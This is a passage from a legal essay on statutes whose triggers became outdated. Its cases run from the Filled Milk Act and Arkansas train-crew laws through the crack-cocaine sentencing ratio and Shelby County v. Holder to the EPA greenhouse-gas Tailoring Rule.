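Morgan relied mainly on under-inclusion, which is usually a weak ground for attacking a law. In 1938 the same company had objected that Congress banned filled milk but left margarine alone, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument because a legislature "may hit at an abuse" without attacking every similar one. Morgan accepted this but held that any distinction must be rational. The argument is stronger with creamers than with margarine, because nobody mistakes margarine for milk, whereas the new products undermined the only reason that had saved the Act in 1944. Still, a judge who took the any-conceivable-facts test literally could have imagined some remaining risk of confusion and upheld the ban.

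No higher court reviewed Morgan's reasoning, because the government gave notice of an appeal and then withdrew it. Strong found the explanation in a 1973 notice from the Food and Drug Administration. The agency agreed with a 1969 White House conference on nutrition that laws like this one should be replaced, and it said it would stop enforcing the Act. The Milnot company needed both a sympathetic judge and an agency that no longer wanted to defend the trigger. Congress did not repeal the Act, and Strong still found the ban in the federal code in the 1980s. He learned about the Milnot case only after he wrote to the distributor of cans marked "FILLED MILK" to ask how they could be legal.

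### The state bans

Milnot then challenged the state laws, beginning with Arkansas's 1925 ban on all filled milk. *Milnot Company v. Arkansas State Board of Health* (1975), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, is a good test of the changed-circumstances argument because the facts were so favourable to Milnot. The state conceded that its product was wholesome, nutritious and accurately labelled. Judge Henley thought the old findings about nutrition were wrong and doubted that customers were still confused. But he declined to hold that the ban lacked a rational basis, because the state might be able to prove at a trial that some similar products were dangerous and that shoppers could not tell the good from the bad.

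Milnot won on equal protection grounds instead. The Arkansas definition was so broad that it also covered nine products the Board of Health allowed, including Similac and Enfamil infant formula, a diet drink and an imitation sour cream. Henley found the board had no rational basis for treating Milnot differently. In West Virginia, officials seized Milnot from three Kroger supermarkets in November 1977 but left cocoa mixes and infant formulas that met the same definition on the shelves. In *Milnot Co. v. Douglas* (1978), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia followed the Arkansas decision.

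These two rulings rested on different grounds from the Illinois one. Morgan had held that Congress's definition drew an irrational line. In Arkansas and West Virginia, the definition covered all the similar products, and officials drew the line by enforcing it against only some of them. In principle, either state could have complied by banning infant formula as well. No sensible official would do that, so the selective enforcement was evidence of how over-inclusive the trigger had become. Officials can keep an outdated law tolerable for years by quietly exempting the harmless cases it covers, but this gives the people they don't exempt a strong argument against enforcement.

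Courts disagreed about whether state bans on filled milk were valid. In 1968 a panel of three federal judges upheld Alabama's ban in *Quality Food Products Inc*, and Washington's highest court upheld that state's ban, while Georgia's highest court struck one down. Florida, Colorado and Idaho followed Georgia within three years. Kansas courts upheld that state's ban in 1940 and again in 1943, when they stopped the sale of Milnot. The Kansas Attorney General considered whether the ban was still valid in 1976, and the state's supreme court overruled its earlier decision and struck the law down in 1983, sixty years after the federal Act.

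### Train crews after steam

A 1968 railway case is closer to what usually happens when a regulated industry claims that a trigger is out of date. A 1907 Arkansas law required railways with more than 50 miles of line to staff any freight train of more than 25 cars with an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. A 1913 law required railways with at least 100 miles of line to use similar crews for switching work in certain cities. The Supreme Court upheld these laws in 1911, 1916 and 1931. Then diesel engines replaced steam, and the fireman no longer had a furnace to tend.

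The railways sued, and after a long hearing the trial judge found that the extra men had "no substantial effect on safety of operations" and were not worth their cost. In *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railroad Co.* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Black's opinion dealt mainly with the railways' claim that the laws burdened interstate commerce and rejected their due-process claim in a few lines.

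The evidence was mixed. A national arbitration board had found that firemen were unnecessary as lookouts in the great majority of cases. But it also found that they were needed in rail yards on engines without a working dead-man control, which stops the train if the engineer collapses. Many Arkansas engines lacked one. Accidents had increased between 1964 and 1966, while railways were cutting their crews. Diesel engines had removed one of the fireman's duties, but trains had become longer and faster, and more cars were using the crossings. The Court thought judges should not resolve such a conflict against the legislature or put a dollar value on the added safety.

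The railways also attacked the mileage trigger. It exempted all 17 of the state's local railways and covered 10 of the 11 interstate ones under the 1907 law, although a long train is presumably just as dangerous however much track its owner has. The Court found enough reason to distinguish railways by mileage. At least one short line kept its trains to 35 miles an hour, while those on longer lines could run at 65 or 75, and small companies were less able to afford extra men. Black wrote that courts may not demand "scientific perfection" in a law's coverage.

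Unlike the Filled Milk Act, the Arkansas laws had recent political support. In 1958 the state's voters had rejected a proposal to repeal them. Calabresi's case for judicial revision depends on legislatures failing to reconsider old laws, but Arkansas voters had reconsidered these. That seems a much better reason for a court not to intervene than the one the Court gave in 1944, when it counted Congress's inaction in the Filled Milk Act's favour.

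### The cocaine ratio

Sometimes a risk changes little, but lawmakers turn out to have been wrong about it. In the 1980s, crack spread through American cities. Dealers make this smokable form of cocaine by boiling powder cocaine with baking soda. As the U.S. Department of Justice's *Kimbrough v. United States* brief explains, smoking produces faster and stronger effects than snorting, so people thought crack was more addictive and destructive than powder. In 1986 Congress set mandatory minimum sentences by weight and counted one gram of crack as 100 grams of powder. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Cocaine Sentencing* points out that someone who intended to distribute five grams of crack would therefore serve considerably more time than someone with a pound of powder.

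The law used the form of the drug as a proxy for the extra danger of crack. By February 1995 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes federal sentencing guidelines, had concluded that the difference in danger was far smaller than 100 to 1. Research might support somewhat higher penalties for crack, according to a passage quoted in the Sixth Circuit's *United States of America v. Anthony Gaines* (1997), but the existing ratio "cannot be recommended". The commission proposed treating crack and powder cocaine equally in its guidelines, but Congress rejected the proposal. In the First Circuit's *United States v. Yusuf Torres* (1997), a defendant claimed that this rejection was unconstitutional.

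Defendants had been challenging the ratio for years, but as of 1995 none had won in a federal appeals court, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Appendix C*. The Second Circuit rejected another challenge that year in *United States v. Manuel Then*. Calabresi, by then a judge on that court, agreed with the result but wrote a separate concurrence, which is the most careful judicial discussion of how new knowledge can make a law irrational.

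Calabresi thought Congress had acted rationally in 1986, given what it knew. Since then, the commission had found little evidence that crack was much more dangerous than powder cocaine. More than 95% of the people convicted of distributing crack in federal court in 1993 were Black or Hispanic, while white defendants made up the largest group in powder cases. Arguments that had failed before might therefore succeed later. If Congress knew all this and deliberately kept the ratio, a court might infer an intent to discriminate. Even without such proof, courts sometimes apply the rational-basis test more strictly where they suspect discrimination, as Minnesota's highest court did in 1991 when it struck down a much milder state ratio of 10 to 3.

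But Calabresi did not want courts to do this often. He asked when a law that once made sense stops having a rational basis, and how much inaction by the legislature should count. His answer was to borrow a technique from the German and Italian constitutional courts, which had occasionally announced that a law was heading towards unconstitutionality, giving parliament time to reconsider before a court had to act. This is a milder form of the power he had proposed as a professor, since the warning itself strikes nothing down. The majority refused to adopt it, and compared such a warning to an advisory opinion, a ruling on a question that no case has yet raised.

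The refusal mattered because Congress took another fifteen years to cut the ratio to 18 to 1, which it did in 2010 (Larkin 2014, *Crack Cocaine and Equal Protection*). A divided panel of the Sixth Circuit then set aside the ten-year minimum sentences of two men convicted in 2005 under the old ratio, but the full court reversed that ruling. In *United States v. Joshua Acoff* (2011), the Second Circuit again rejected the constitutional challenge and held that the new ratio did not apply to earlier crimes. Calabresi concurred again, writing that the majority in *Then* had been wrong to reject the European method. He argued that if a court warns that a law is becoming unconstitutional and the legislature fixes it, courts should assume that the change also covers cases still on appeal unless the legislature says otherwise. Congress did not extend the 2010 change to people already serving the old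 sentences until 2018.

### Which constitutional tests allow the argument

The two halves of Calabresi's argument in *Then* rely on different kinds of constitutional test. *Changed Circumstances and Judicial Review* (Ponomarenko, 2014) develops this distinction into a general theory. Some tests concern a law's substance, either forbidding certain kinds of law outright or requiring a particular fit between a law's means and its ends. Ponomarenko argues that a court applying such a test must at least consider whether circumstances have changed enough to justify striking the law down, because the fit can get worse. Other tests concern motive and depend only on whether the legislature that passed the law had a forbidden purpose. Later events cannot change what legislators intended, so a court should generally look only at the facts as they stood when the law took effect.

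This explains why the cocaine defendants needed Congress to act again before they could use the racial disparity. Evidence from 1993 shows little about the motives of legislators in 1986, but it could show a great deal about those of legislators who reaffirmed the ratio in 1995. Rational-basis review, by contrast, concerns a law's substance, so challengers can argue that circumstances have changed. Ponomarenko's distinction addresses only when a court should consider that argument. Challengers must still show the fit that the applicable test requires, and the rational-basis test requires very little. They have had more success under more demanding tests, as in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), where the Supreme Court struck down a Voting Rights Act formula that relied on old election data.

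State constitutions can also be more demanding. Florida's supreme court cited *Chastleton* in *North Broward Hospital District v. Kalitan* (2017), when it struck down limits on damages for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases. The legislature had adopted the limits in response to a crisis in malpractice insurance, and the court found no evidence that the crisis was continuing. In 2025 North Carolina's supreme court held that courts must look closely at the facts when they hear a claim under the state's guarantee of the "fruits of labor", and that a lower court had been wrong to apply rational-basis review (North Carolina Lawyers Weekly, *Constitutional*, 2025). That decision did not depend on changed facts, but this kind of test gives a business a much better chance to prove that a law's factual basis is gone.

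Federal law has not moved in the same direction. The Supreme Court repeated the any-conceivable-facts test in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025). That December, Pacific Legal Foundation petitioned the justices in *Swanson v. Hilgers* (2025) to reconsider rational-basis review, describing the lower courts as deeply divided over almost every aspect of it. The foundation litigates against economic regulation and has an interest in finding such a division, but the disagreement goes back at least to 1938, when Stone promised challengers a hearing on the facts and then told judges not to weigh them.

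## The Voting Rights Act formula that relied on old election data

In 2006, Congress renewed the Voting Rights Act formula used to decide which parts of the country needed federal permission to change their voting rules. The vote was 390 to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. Shelby County, Alabama, sued in 2010, and five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the formula in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013).

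### How the formula chose places

The Fifteenth Amendment has forbidden racial discrimination in voting since 1870, but Southern states evaded it for most of the next century. From the 1890s they used literacy tests and similar devices, which local officials could easily manipulate to keep Black people from registering. Lawsuits did little good because preparing one case could take 6,000 hours of work on registration records, and a state that lost could switch to a device that the court's order did not cover.

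Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 barred certain states and localities from putting any change in voting procedure into effect until the Attorney General or three federal judges in Washington had approved it, a process called *preclearance*. They had to prove that the change was not meant to restrict anyone's vote because of race and would not do so in practice. The requirement applied to both a state's new identification law and a small town's decision to move a polling station.

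Under the trigger in Section 4(b), Section 5 applied to a state or county if it had used a literacy test or similar device in November 1964 and if registration or turnout there was below 50% in that year's presidential election. Six whole states met both conditions (Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and Virginia), along with 39 counties in North Carolina and one in Arizona. In 1970 Congress added the 1968 election, which brought in counties in California, New Hampshire and New York. In 1975 it added the 1972 election and began to count English-only voting materials as a device in places with a large language minority. That brought in Alaska, Arizona and Texas.

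Congress renewed preclearance in 1982 for 25 years and in 2006 for another 25 without adding later election dates to the formula. Until 2031, election data from 1972 or earlier would have determined which jurisdictions needed preclearance.

In 1965, Congress started with states where it had good evidence of discrimination, then wrote criteria that covered them. The two conditions, use of a voting test and low turnout, made sense together because the tests excluded Black voters and so lowered turnout. But neither condition mentioned race, and the formula counted turnout for all races combined.

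Preclearance also had a sunset clause, originally set at five years. The clause forced Congress to vote on whether to keep preclearance, but Congress could renew it without reconsidering which places it covered. The law professor Nathaniel Persily wrote in 2007 that the most one could say for the old formula was that it was the best politically feasible option, or that changing it would upset settled expectations.

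### The warning in *Northwest Austin*

A small utility district in Travis County, Texas, brought the first challenge to the 2006 renewal. Texas had created the district in 1987, fifteen years after the formula's last date, and nobody had any evidence that it had ever discriminated. But it had an elected board, so it needed preclearance for any change to its elections. The district asked to *bail out* of this requirement. The Act allowed this for places that could show, among other things, that for ten years they had used no forbidden test and received no valid objection from the Attorney General, and that they had made constructive efforts to stop the intimidation of voters. If it could not bail out, the district wanted the Court to hold Section 5 unconstitutional.

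In *Northwest Austin Municipal Utility District Number One v. Holder* (2009), eight U.S. Supreme Court justices decided only the district's request to bail out. A lower court had held that only states, counties and bodies that register voters could seek bail-out. The justices held that every local government body could seek it, partly because only 17 of more than 12,000 covered bodies had bailed out since 1982.

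Chief Justice Roberts then explained his doubts about the rest of the law at length. The formula relied on data more than 35 years old, and the racial gap in registration and turnout was smaller in the states it originally covered than in the country as a whole. He wrote that the Act "imposes current burdens and must be justified by current needs", and that past success alone did not justify keeping it.

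This came close to the advance warning that Calabresi had recommended in the crack cocaine cases. Congress had four years to respond and changed nothing. In 2013 Roberts cited that failure when he wrote that the Court had "no choice". The warning gave Congress a reason to act but did not make acting easier, because someone would still have had to propose a new list of states.

### The majority in *Shelby County*

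Shelby County did not seek bail-out, because the Attorney General had recently objected to voting changes proposed within the county. It argued instead that the formula was invalid. Roberts, writing for the majority, accepted that the formula had been sound in 1965 and compared voter registration rates from that time with those Congress had before it in 2006.

| Registered voters (%) | White, 1965 | Black, 1965 | Gap | White, 2004 | Black, 2004 | Gap |
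|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 69.2 | 19.3 | 49.9 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 0.9 |
| Mississippi | 69.9 | 6.7 | 63.2 | 72.3 | 76.1 | −3.8 |
| Virginia | 61.1 | 38.3 | 22.8 | 68.2 | 57.4 | 10.8 |

Virginia had the largest remaining gap between white and Black voter registration of the six original states. Chief Justice Roberts noted that Black turnout exceeded white turnout in five of the six in 2012. The Attorney General had objected to 14.2% of proposed changes in the first decade of preclearance, but to 0.16% in the last decade before the 2006 renewal. Literacy tests had been illegal nationwide for over 40 years. Roberts wrote that if Congress had started from scratch in 2006, it "plainly could not have enacted the ...".

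The 2012 turnout figures are weaker evidence than they look. The Brennan Center's *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout, 2008–2022* (2024) attributes the small racial gaps that year to Barack Obama's candidacy and notes that the Census Bureau's survey, on which most research had relied, overstates minority turnout. The centre campaigns for wider voting access and had filed a brief defending the Act, but both criticisms are reasonable. The 1965 comparison still holds because the change is far too large for survey error to explain.

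The government argued that the formula only had to cover the right places, since Congress had chosen the places first and the criteria afterwards. Roberts replied that the government had not even tried to show that the criteria were still relevant. Congress had collected more than 15,000 pages of evidence before the renewal but had not used them to write a new formula, and Roberts refused to update the statute on its behalf.

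Preclearance had also come to be used mostly against a different harm from the one the formula was built to detect. The formula measured access to the ballot, while much of the recent evidence concerned *vote dilution*, such as redrawing districts so that minority votes count for less. *Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Komisarchik and White, 2025) reports that the Justice Department reviewed 556,268 proposed changes between 1965 and 2013 and classed only about 45,000 of them as concerning voter registration.

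The Court struck down only the formula. Section 5 is still law, but it applies nowhere until Congress writes a new formula, which it has not done.

### Ginsburg's dissent

Justice Ginsburg, writing in dissent for four justices, began by asking whether Congress or the Court should decide if covered places still needed supervision. The Fifteenth Amendment gives Congress the power to enforce it, and Congress had held 21 hearings before concluding that they did. She thought the majority had barely looked at the record from those hearings.

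Roberts agreed that the improvement he described was largely the law's own effect, and Ginsburg argued that it would not last without the law. Covered places were still trying to weaken Black voters' power. In 2001 the mayor and all-white board of aldermen of Kilmichael, Mississippi, cancelled the town's election after an unprecedented number of Black candidates entered. The Justice Department made the town hold it, and voters elected their first Black mayor and three Black aldermen. In 2008 Calera, a city in Shelby County itself, redrew its districts and eliminated its only Black-majority district. The department objected, but the city held the election anyway. The Black councilman lost his seat and regained it only after the department went to court.

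Her strongest evidence was a study by the law professor Ellen Katz of lawsuits under Section 2 of the Act, which bans racial discrimination in voting nationwide. Covered places had less than 25% of the population but accounted for 56% of the successful suits since 1982, nearly four times the rate elsewhere after adjusting for population. Preclearance should have made the covered rate lower than the rate elsewhere, because it stopped the most obviously discriminatory changes before anyone had to sue, so the comparison probably understated the difference in risk.

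Judge Williams, who dissented in the appeals court, broke the same suits down by state. He found that the five worst uncovered states had worse records than eight of the covered ones, and that Arizona and Alaska, both covered, had no successful reported suit in 24 years. He conceded that a narrower formula covering Alabama and a few others might be defensible. The study is good evidence that the old list was better than chance, but it shows that Congress could have drawn up a better one.

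Ginsburg answered that the Act already corrected the list case by case. Nearly 200 jurisdictions had bailed out, and since 1984 the Justice Department had consented to every application from an eligible one. Bail-out made coverage work like a rebuttable presumption. Courts could also *bail in* places the formula had missed, requiring preclearance there after finding constitutional violations, as they had done with New Mexico and Arkansas. This is one of the best-designed ways of correcting a proxy trigger, but it was slow. Under 2% of the 12,000 covered bodies had bailed out, and bail-in came only after someone had won a case.

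Finally, she argued that Shelby County was the wrong party to bring the challenge. Alabama had the second-highest rate of successful Section 2 suits in the country, after Mississippi, and courts do not usually let a party whom a law validly covers attack it because it might wrongly cover others. Roberts compared the county to a driver stopped under a policy of stopping all redheads, who could object to the policy even if his licence had expired. The analogy assumes the point in dispute, that the formula was as unrelated to current discrimination as hair colour is to expired licences. But the formula still covered the two states with the worst records.

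### A trigger that suppresses its own evidence

Ginsburg wrote that dropping preclearance because conditions had improved was "like throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". She also described a "catch-22" for a Congress that has to justify renewal. If the law works, there is less evidence of discrimination, so opponents can say it isn't needed. If it fails, there is plenty of evidence but little reason to renew a law that has not helped.

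Roberts objected that if deterrence can explain any good record, however long it lasts, no record could ever count against the law. Ginsburg agreed that a bare claim of deterrence would not be enough.

The filled-milk cases did not raise this problem, because the ban had not put vitamins into the product. With preclearance, a clean record is consistent with both sides' accounts, so it is only weak evidence that the danger has gone. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the danger in a covered county has gone or that it persists. If it has gone, the county will certainly have a clean record. If it persists, preclearance keeps the record clean 90% of the time. After seeing a clean record, the official should put the chance that the danger persists at 0.9/1.9, or 47%, down from 50%. In an uncovered county where a persisting danger would leave the record clean only 20% of the time,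 a clean record should lower the same 50% estimate to 0.2/1.2, or 17%.

One way around this is to count attempts, since a law that blocks a discriminatory change leaves a record of the proposal. Ginsburg noted that the Justice Department made 490 objections between 1965 and 1982 and 626 between 1982 and 2004, or about 28 or 29 a year in both periods. The rate later fell, as Komisarchik and White cite 76 objections between 2000 and 2012, about six a year. Deterrence affects this count too. After 1982, places altered or withdrew more than 800 proposals when officials asked for more information, and others presumably learned what not to propose.

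Katz's method was better because it used a law that applied everywhere. Congress could also have released places gradually and monitored their conduct. Bail-out does this to a degree, and courts kept the power to restore coverage for ten years afterwards. But only the places with the cleanest records qualify, so their good behaviour after release shows little about the other covered places.

Putting new data into the old formula would not have worked. No place could still use a literacy test, and preclearance had raised registration, so the formula would have released the places where the law had worked. Data from before the law took effect have the advantage that the law cannot have changed them, but they also cannot reflect any real improvement since then. A good replacement would have needed a different measure, such as each place's recent preclearance objections and court losses.

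### Why the Court was stricter than usual

The formula would probably have survived the any-conceivable-facts test, because the government could have defended it with Katz's study or with deterrence, whether or not Congress had relied on either when it chose the criteria. Roberts instead required the criteria themselves to make sense in light of current conditions.

Roberts gave two main reasons. First, the federal government has no general right to veto state laws before they take effect, and the Constitutional Convention had rejected a proposal to grant one. Second, preclearance applied to only nine states and some additional counties, contrary to what he called the principle of "equal sovereignty" among the states. He added that Congress had meant these measures to be temporary and had made them more demanding in 2006 even as conditions improved.

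Ginsburg replied that the Court had settled the standard in 1966, when it let Congress use "any rational means" against racial discrimination in voting. The Court had also held that year that the equality of states concerned only the terms on which they join the Union. Roberts acknowledged that holding but relied on a passage from *Northwest Austin*, which had left the constitutional question undecided. Ginsburg had the better argument on precedent. The majority also never named the test it applied, which makes the decision hard to extend. A company challenging an outdated threshold can quote the line about current needs, but the Court imposed that requirement because of state sovereignty, which a company does not have.

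### What happened to voting rules and turnout

Within 24 hours of the Shelby County decision in 2013, Texas's attorney general announced that a voter identification law blocked by federal review would take effect at once. North Carolina soon required photo identification, cut early voting and ended same-day registration. A federal appeals court struck down North Carolina's law in 2016, finding that it targeted Black voters with "almost surgical precision", but the case had taken three years, a delay of the kind Congress had wanted to avoid in 1965.

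The effect on turnout is more disputed. Most studies compare how formerly covered places and other places changed after 2013, a *difference-in-differences* design that removes national trends. Komisarchik and White did this by county with voter files and census data. They found a clear change in voter identification laws and mixed evidence about local election administration, but no significant widening through 2020 of the gaps in registration or turnout between white voters and Black or Hispanic voters. Raze's 2022 doctoral dissertation, which used survey responses checked against voting records, also found no wider gap between Black and white turnout.

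*Disparate Racial Impacts of Shelby County v. Holder on Voter Turnout* (Billings, Braun and colleagues, 2022) compared individual census blocks in general elections from 2006 to 2018. Among registered voters, Black turnout fell by about one percentage point relative to white turnout, and by more in counties with larger Black and Hispanic populations. The study used a list of people registered in 2020, so it could not measure any effect on registration.

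The largest estimates come from nearly a billion voting records for 2008 to 2022. The Brennan Center estimates that by 2022 the gap between white and Black turnout in formerly covered areas was about 5 points larger than it would have been with preclearance, and the white-nonwhite gap about 4 points larger. The gap grew almost twice as quickly there as in comparable places. *How the Supreme Court Exploded the Racial Turnout Gap*, Morris and Miller's summary of their *Journal of Politics* paper, also reports that the gap grew twice as fast in formerly covered counties. Kevin Morris worked on both studies, so they do not independently confirm each other.

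The studies may disagree partly because they cover different years. The Brennan Center found that the effect grew with each election and was largest in 2022, after the other studies' data end. Billings and colleagues note that anger at new restrictions can bring people out to vote, and that this reaction may fade. But the Brennan Center's years before the ruling are 2008, 2010 and 2012, and Obama was on the ballot in two of them. If his candidacy raised Black turnout more in the South than elsewhere, the turnout gap would have widened somewhat even without the ruling. Most likely, the ruling changed voting rules quickly but widened turnout gaps slowly, by a few points at most. None of these studies found anything close to the 50-point registration gaps of 1965, though a few points can decide a close election.

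Votebeat (2024) reported Morris's point that the effects were largest in counties that had received an objection letter from the Justice Department while preclearance was in force. Congress already had those letters in 2006, and if Morris is right, they show that a county's recent conduct was a useful guide to its risk.

### Federal voting-rights law in 2026

When the Court struck down the formula, Roberts stressed that Section 2's nationwide ban on racial discrimination in voting remained. Since 1982, that section had prohibited practices with discriminatory results, even without proof of intent. On 29 April 2026, Justice Alito's opinion for a 6–3 Court in *Louisiana v. Callais* narrowed it sharply. Louisiana had drawn a second majority-Black congressional district after a federal judge found that its earlier map probably violated Section 2. The Court held that the Act had not required the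 new district and that the map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander.

In *Callais*, Alito relied on the text of Section 2 and on constitutional limits on the use of race, rather than on the data being outdated, as the Court had in *Shelby County*. The cases are somewhat similar, though, because he said that his revised test "reflects important developments" in the 40 years since the Court adopted the old one, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court weakens Voting Rights Act in major redistricting case*. Plaintiffs now need evidence supporting a strong inference that a state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. They must also offer alternative maps that meet the state's legitimate political goals and separate the effects of race from those of party, as The Advocate's *Samuel Alito justified a Supreme Court ruling that threatens majority-Black voting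 districts* explains. Justice Kagan, in dissent, called proving a racial motive "well-nigh impossible".

The change affects cases already under way. *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (Bedillion, 2026) describes how Black voters in Mississippi lost a victory that was supposed to lead to special elections for the state supreme court under fairer maps. The bail-in provision never depended on the formula, and Morris and Miller note that some places have had to submit a limited set of changes for review since 2013. But a court can bail a place in only after finding a constitutional violation. *Callais* also makes it harder to write the new formula that Roberts invited, because plaintiffs will win fewer lawsuits of the kind Katz counted.

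## Greenhouse gases and permit thresholds written for other pollutants

In *Shelby County*, the Supreme Court left it to Congress to replace an outdated formula that Congress had written. A year later, the Court had to decide whether a federal agency could change a number in the Clean Air Act after the agency had concluded that applying the number would be absurd.

### What the tonnage stood for

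The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, has two permit programmes for factories, power plants and other stationary sources. A company that wants to build or expand a "major" facility first needs a construction permit under the Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) programme. A facility is major if it could emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons for certain types of plant. Under Title V, a facility that could emit 100 tons a year needs an operating permit.

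Justice Scalia (2014) explained in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* that both permits are demanding. An applicant for a construction permit must submit a detailed scientific study of the pollution the plant might cause, and must use the "best available control technology" for every regulated pollutant it emits. State officials must hold a public hearing and decide on the application within a year. The operating permit mostly gathers a plant's existing duties into one document, but the operator must then certify compliance every year and submit to inspections.

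Congress used tonnage thresholds as a proxy for large industrial plants, which caused most of the pollution and could afford the permit process. Justice Breyer, who dissented in part in the Supreme Court case *UARG v EPA*, collected evidence of this. A 1977 Senate report called the procedure reasonable for new power stations and steel mills but potentially unreasonable for a small petrol distributor's storage tanks or a junior college's heating plant. Senator Edmund Muskie, the main sponsor, told colleagues that the procedure would not cover houses, dairies, schools or grocery stores. Tonnage worked well for soot and sulphur dioxide because only a large plant emits that much of either.

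Carbon dioxide is different because it is a main product of burning fuel rather than a minor by-product. A gas boiler emits about 117 pounds of it for every million British thermal units of heat. Officials usually assume that a source runs continuously when they calculate what it could emit. On that assumption, a boiler rated at half a million units an hour, about as powerful as five large home furnaces, would emit 250 tons of carbon dioxide a year but only about a fifth of a ton of nitrogen oxides.

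The permit thresholds became a problem only when greenhouse gases became a regulated pollutant. In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases fall within the Act's general definition of an air pollutant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found in 2009 that they endanger public health and welfare, and its first greenhouse-gas standards for new cars took effect on 2 January 2011. Since 1978 EPA had read "any air pollutant" in the construction-permit trigger to mean any pollutant regulated under the Act. On that reading, the car standards would bring apartment blocks and offices into the permit programmes on the same day. Emitting 250 tons of soot was still a reliable sign of a large factory, but the trigger failed because a court ruling and a rule about cars had extended it to a substance that Congress had not considered when it chose the number.

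Scalia repeated EPA's estimates of what would follow.

| | Before | With greenhouse gases at 100 or 250 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit applications a year | about 800 | nearly 82,000 |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $12 million | over $1.5 billion |
| Sources that need an operating permit | under 15,000 | about 6.1 million |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $62 million | $21 billion |

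The newly covered sources would also have paid a total of $147 billion for operating permits, or about $24,000 each. The cost to officials of each construction permit would have risen only from roughly $15,000 to $18,000, but there would have been so many more permits that EPA expected decade-long delays, which would have stopped construction projects around the country.

### The Tailoring Rule

EPA's solution was the *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule* (2010), usually called the Tailoring Rule. EPA counted six greenhouse gases together in tons of *carbon dioxide equivalent*, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, and phased in the permits, starting with the largest emitters.

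- From 2 January 2011, no plant needed a permit because of its greenhouse gases alone. Plants that needed a construction permit anyway, because of other pollutants, had to control greenhouse gases as well if their project added at least 75,000 tons a year.
- From 1 July 2011, a plant that could emit 100,000 tons a year needed permits on that ground alone. A plant of that size also needed a construction permit for any change that added 75,000 tons.
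- EPA promised to consider lower thresholds later, but ruled out going below 50,000 tons before 30 April 2016. In 2012 it decided to leave the thresholds where they were for the time being.

EPA's new threshold of 100,000 tons was 400 times the statute's 250-ton threshold and 1,000 times its 100-ton threshold. EPA relied on three legal doctrines to justify the change. First, courts sometimes decline to read a statute literally when the result would be senseless or would defeat the statute's purpose. Second, courts presume that Congress does not order officials to do the impossible, so an agency may depart from the text as far as it must to make a programme workable. Third, an agency may carry out a large task in steps if it remains on track to finish.

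The third doctrine could support only a delay, so EPA proposed to rely on the absurdity argument if it ever exempted small sources permanently. That argument was awkward for EPA, which also insisted that Congress had clearly meant the programmes to cover greenhouse gases. If covering them at the statutory tonnage produced absurd results, perhaps Congress had not meant to cover them at all.

### How the Court reasoned

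Five justices accepted that alternative. Scalia's opinion first addressed EPA's belief that the words "any air pollutant" left it no choice. He pointed out that EPA had read those words narrowly for decades. In a programme about haze, for example, it took "any pollutant" to mean pollutants that impair visibility. Nobody thought that a large emitter of steam or oxygen needed a permit. The broad definition in *Massachusetts* described which substances EPA may consider regulating, but did not require every programme to cover all of them.

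EPA's reading could still have been permissible even if the Act did not compel it. Courts at that time deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine named after the 1984 case *Chevron*. Scalia held that EPA's interpretation was unreasonable. EPA had written that requiring permits at the statutory tonnage would make the programmes "unrecognizable to the Congress that designed" them. He added that an agency claiming power over a significant part of the economy under an old statute needs clear authorisation from Congress, an idea now called the major questions doctrine.

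EPA's last defence was that the new thresholds solved the problem. Scalia replied that a number is about as unambiguous as a statutory term can be, and that executing the laws does not include revising "clear statutory terms that turn out not to work in practice". The government also could not present the Tailoring Rule as a decision about whom to prosecute, because an agency short of staff can choose whom to inspect first but cannot make unlawful conduct lawful. If EPA had merely promised to leave small sources alone, the owner of an apartment block emitting 300 tons would still have been breaking the law, and private citizens could have sued under the Act, with penalties of up to $37,500 a day.

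The Court then allowed EPA to keep most of what it wanted. It held, by seven votes to two, that EPA could require plants that already needed a construction permit because of other pollutants to use the best available technology for greenhouse gases too. Congress had required that technology for "each pollutant subject to regulation" under the Act, which is more specific than "any air pollutant", and the burden fell on companies already in the programme. The government's lawyer had told the justices that these plants produced about 83% of greenhouse-gas emissions from American stationary sources, and that the additional plants EPA had hoped to reach under its new thresholds produced about 3%.

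Even here, EPA had to justify its threshold of 75,000 tons. Congress set the tonnage that makes a plant major, but it did not say how much of a pollutant a major plant must emit before the technology requirement applies. EPA had long filled that gap by setting a *de minimis* level for each pollutant, below which emissions are too small to matter. It could do the same for greenhouse gases, but had never claimed that 75,000 tons was such a level, and had conceded that the true level might be "well below" that. EPA could therefore set a threshold for a new pollutant where Congress had left the amount open, but could not change a number Congress had written into the statute.

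### The dissenters' reading

Breyer, writing for four justices, agreed that 250 tons was far too low for greenhouse gases and that the Court should read an unwritten exception into the Act. The majority read "any air pollutant" to exclude pollutants that make the threshold unworkable, but Breyer read "any source" to exclude sources too small to be worth regulating. An office building would need no permit under either reading. A large plant that emitted only greenhouse gases would need one under Breyer's reading but not the majority's.

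He supported this with the maxim that a law ceases when the reason for it does, in roughly the limited sense Scalia had defended in *Rogers*.

Breyer better explained the purpose of the 250-ton threshold. Congress chose it to separate large plants from small ones, and his exception keeps that division, whereas the majority's exempts the largest emitters along with the smallest. As Justice Alito pointed out in a separate opinion, a plant could now emit unlimited greenhouse gases without needing a permit. But Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, thought greenhouse gases did not belong in the programme at all, and he complained that the majority read "pollutant" narrowly in the permit trigger and literally in the technology requirement.

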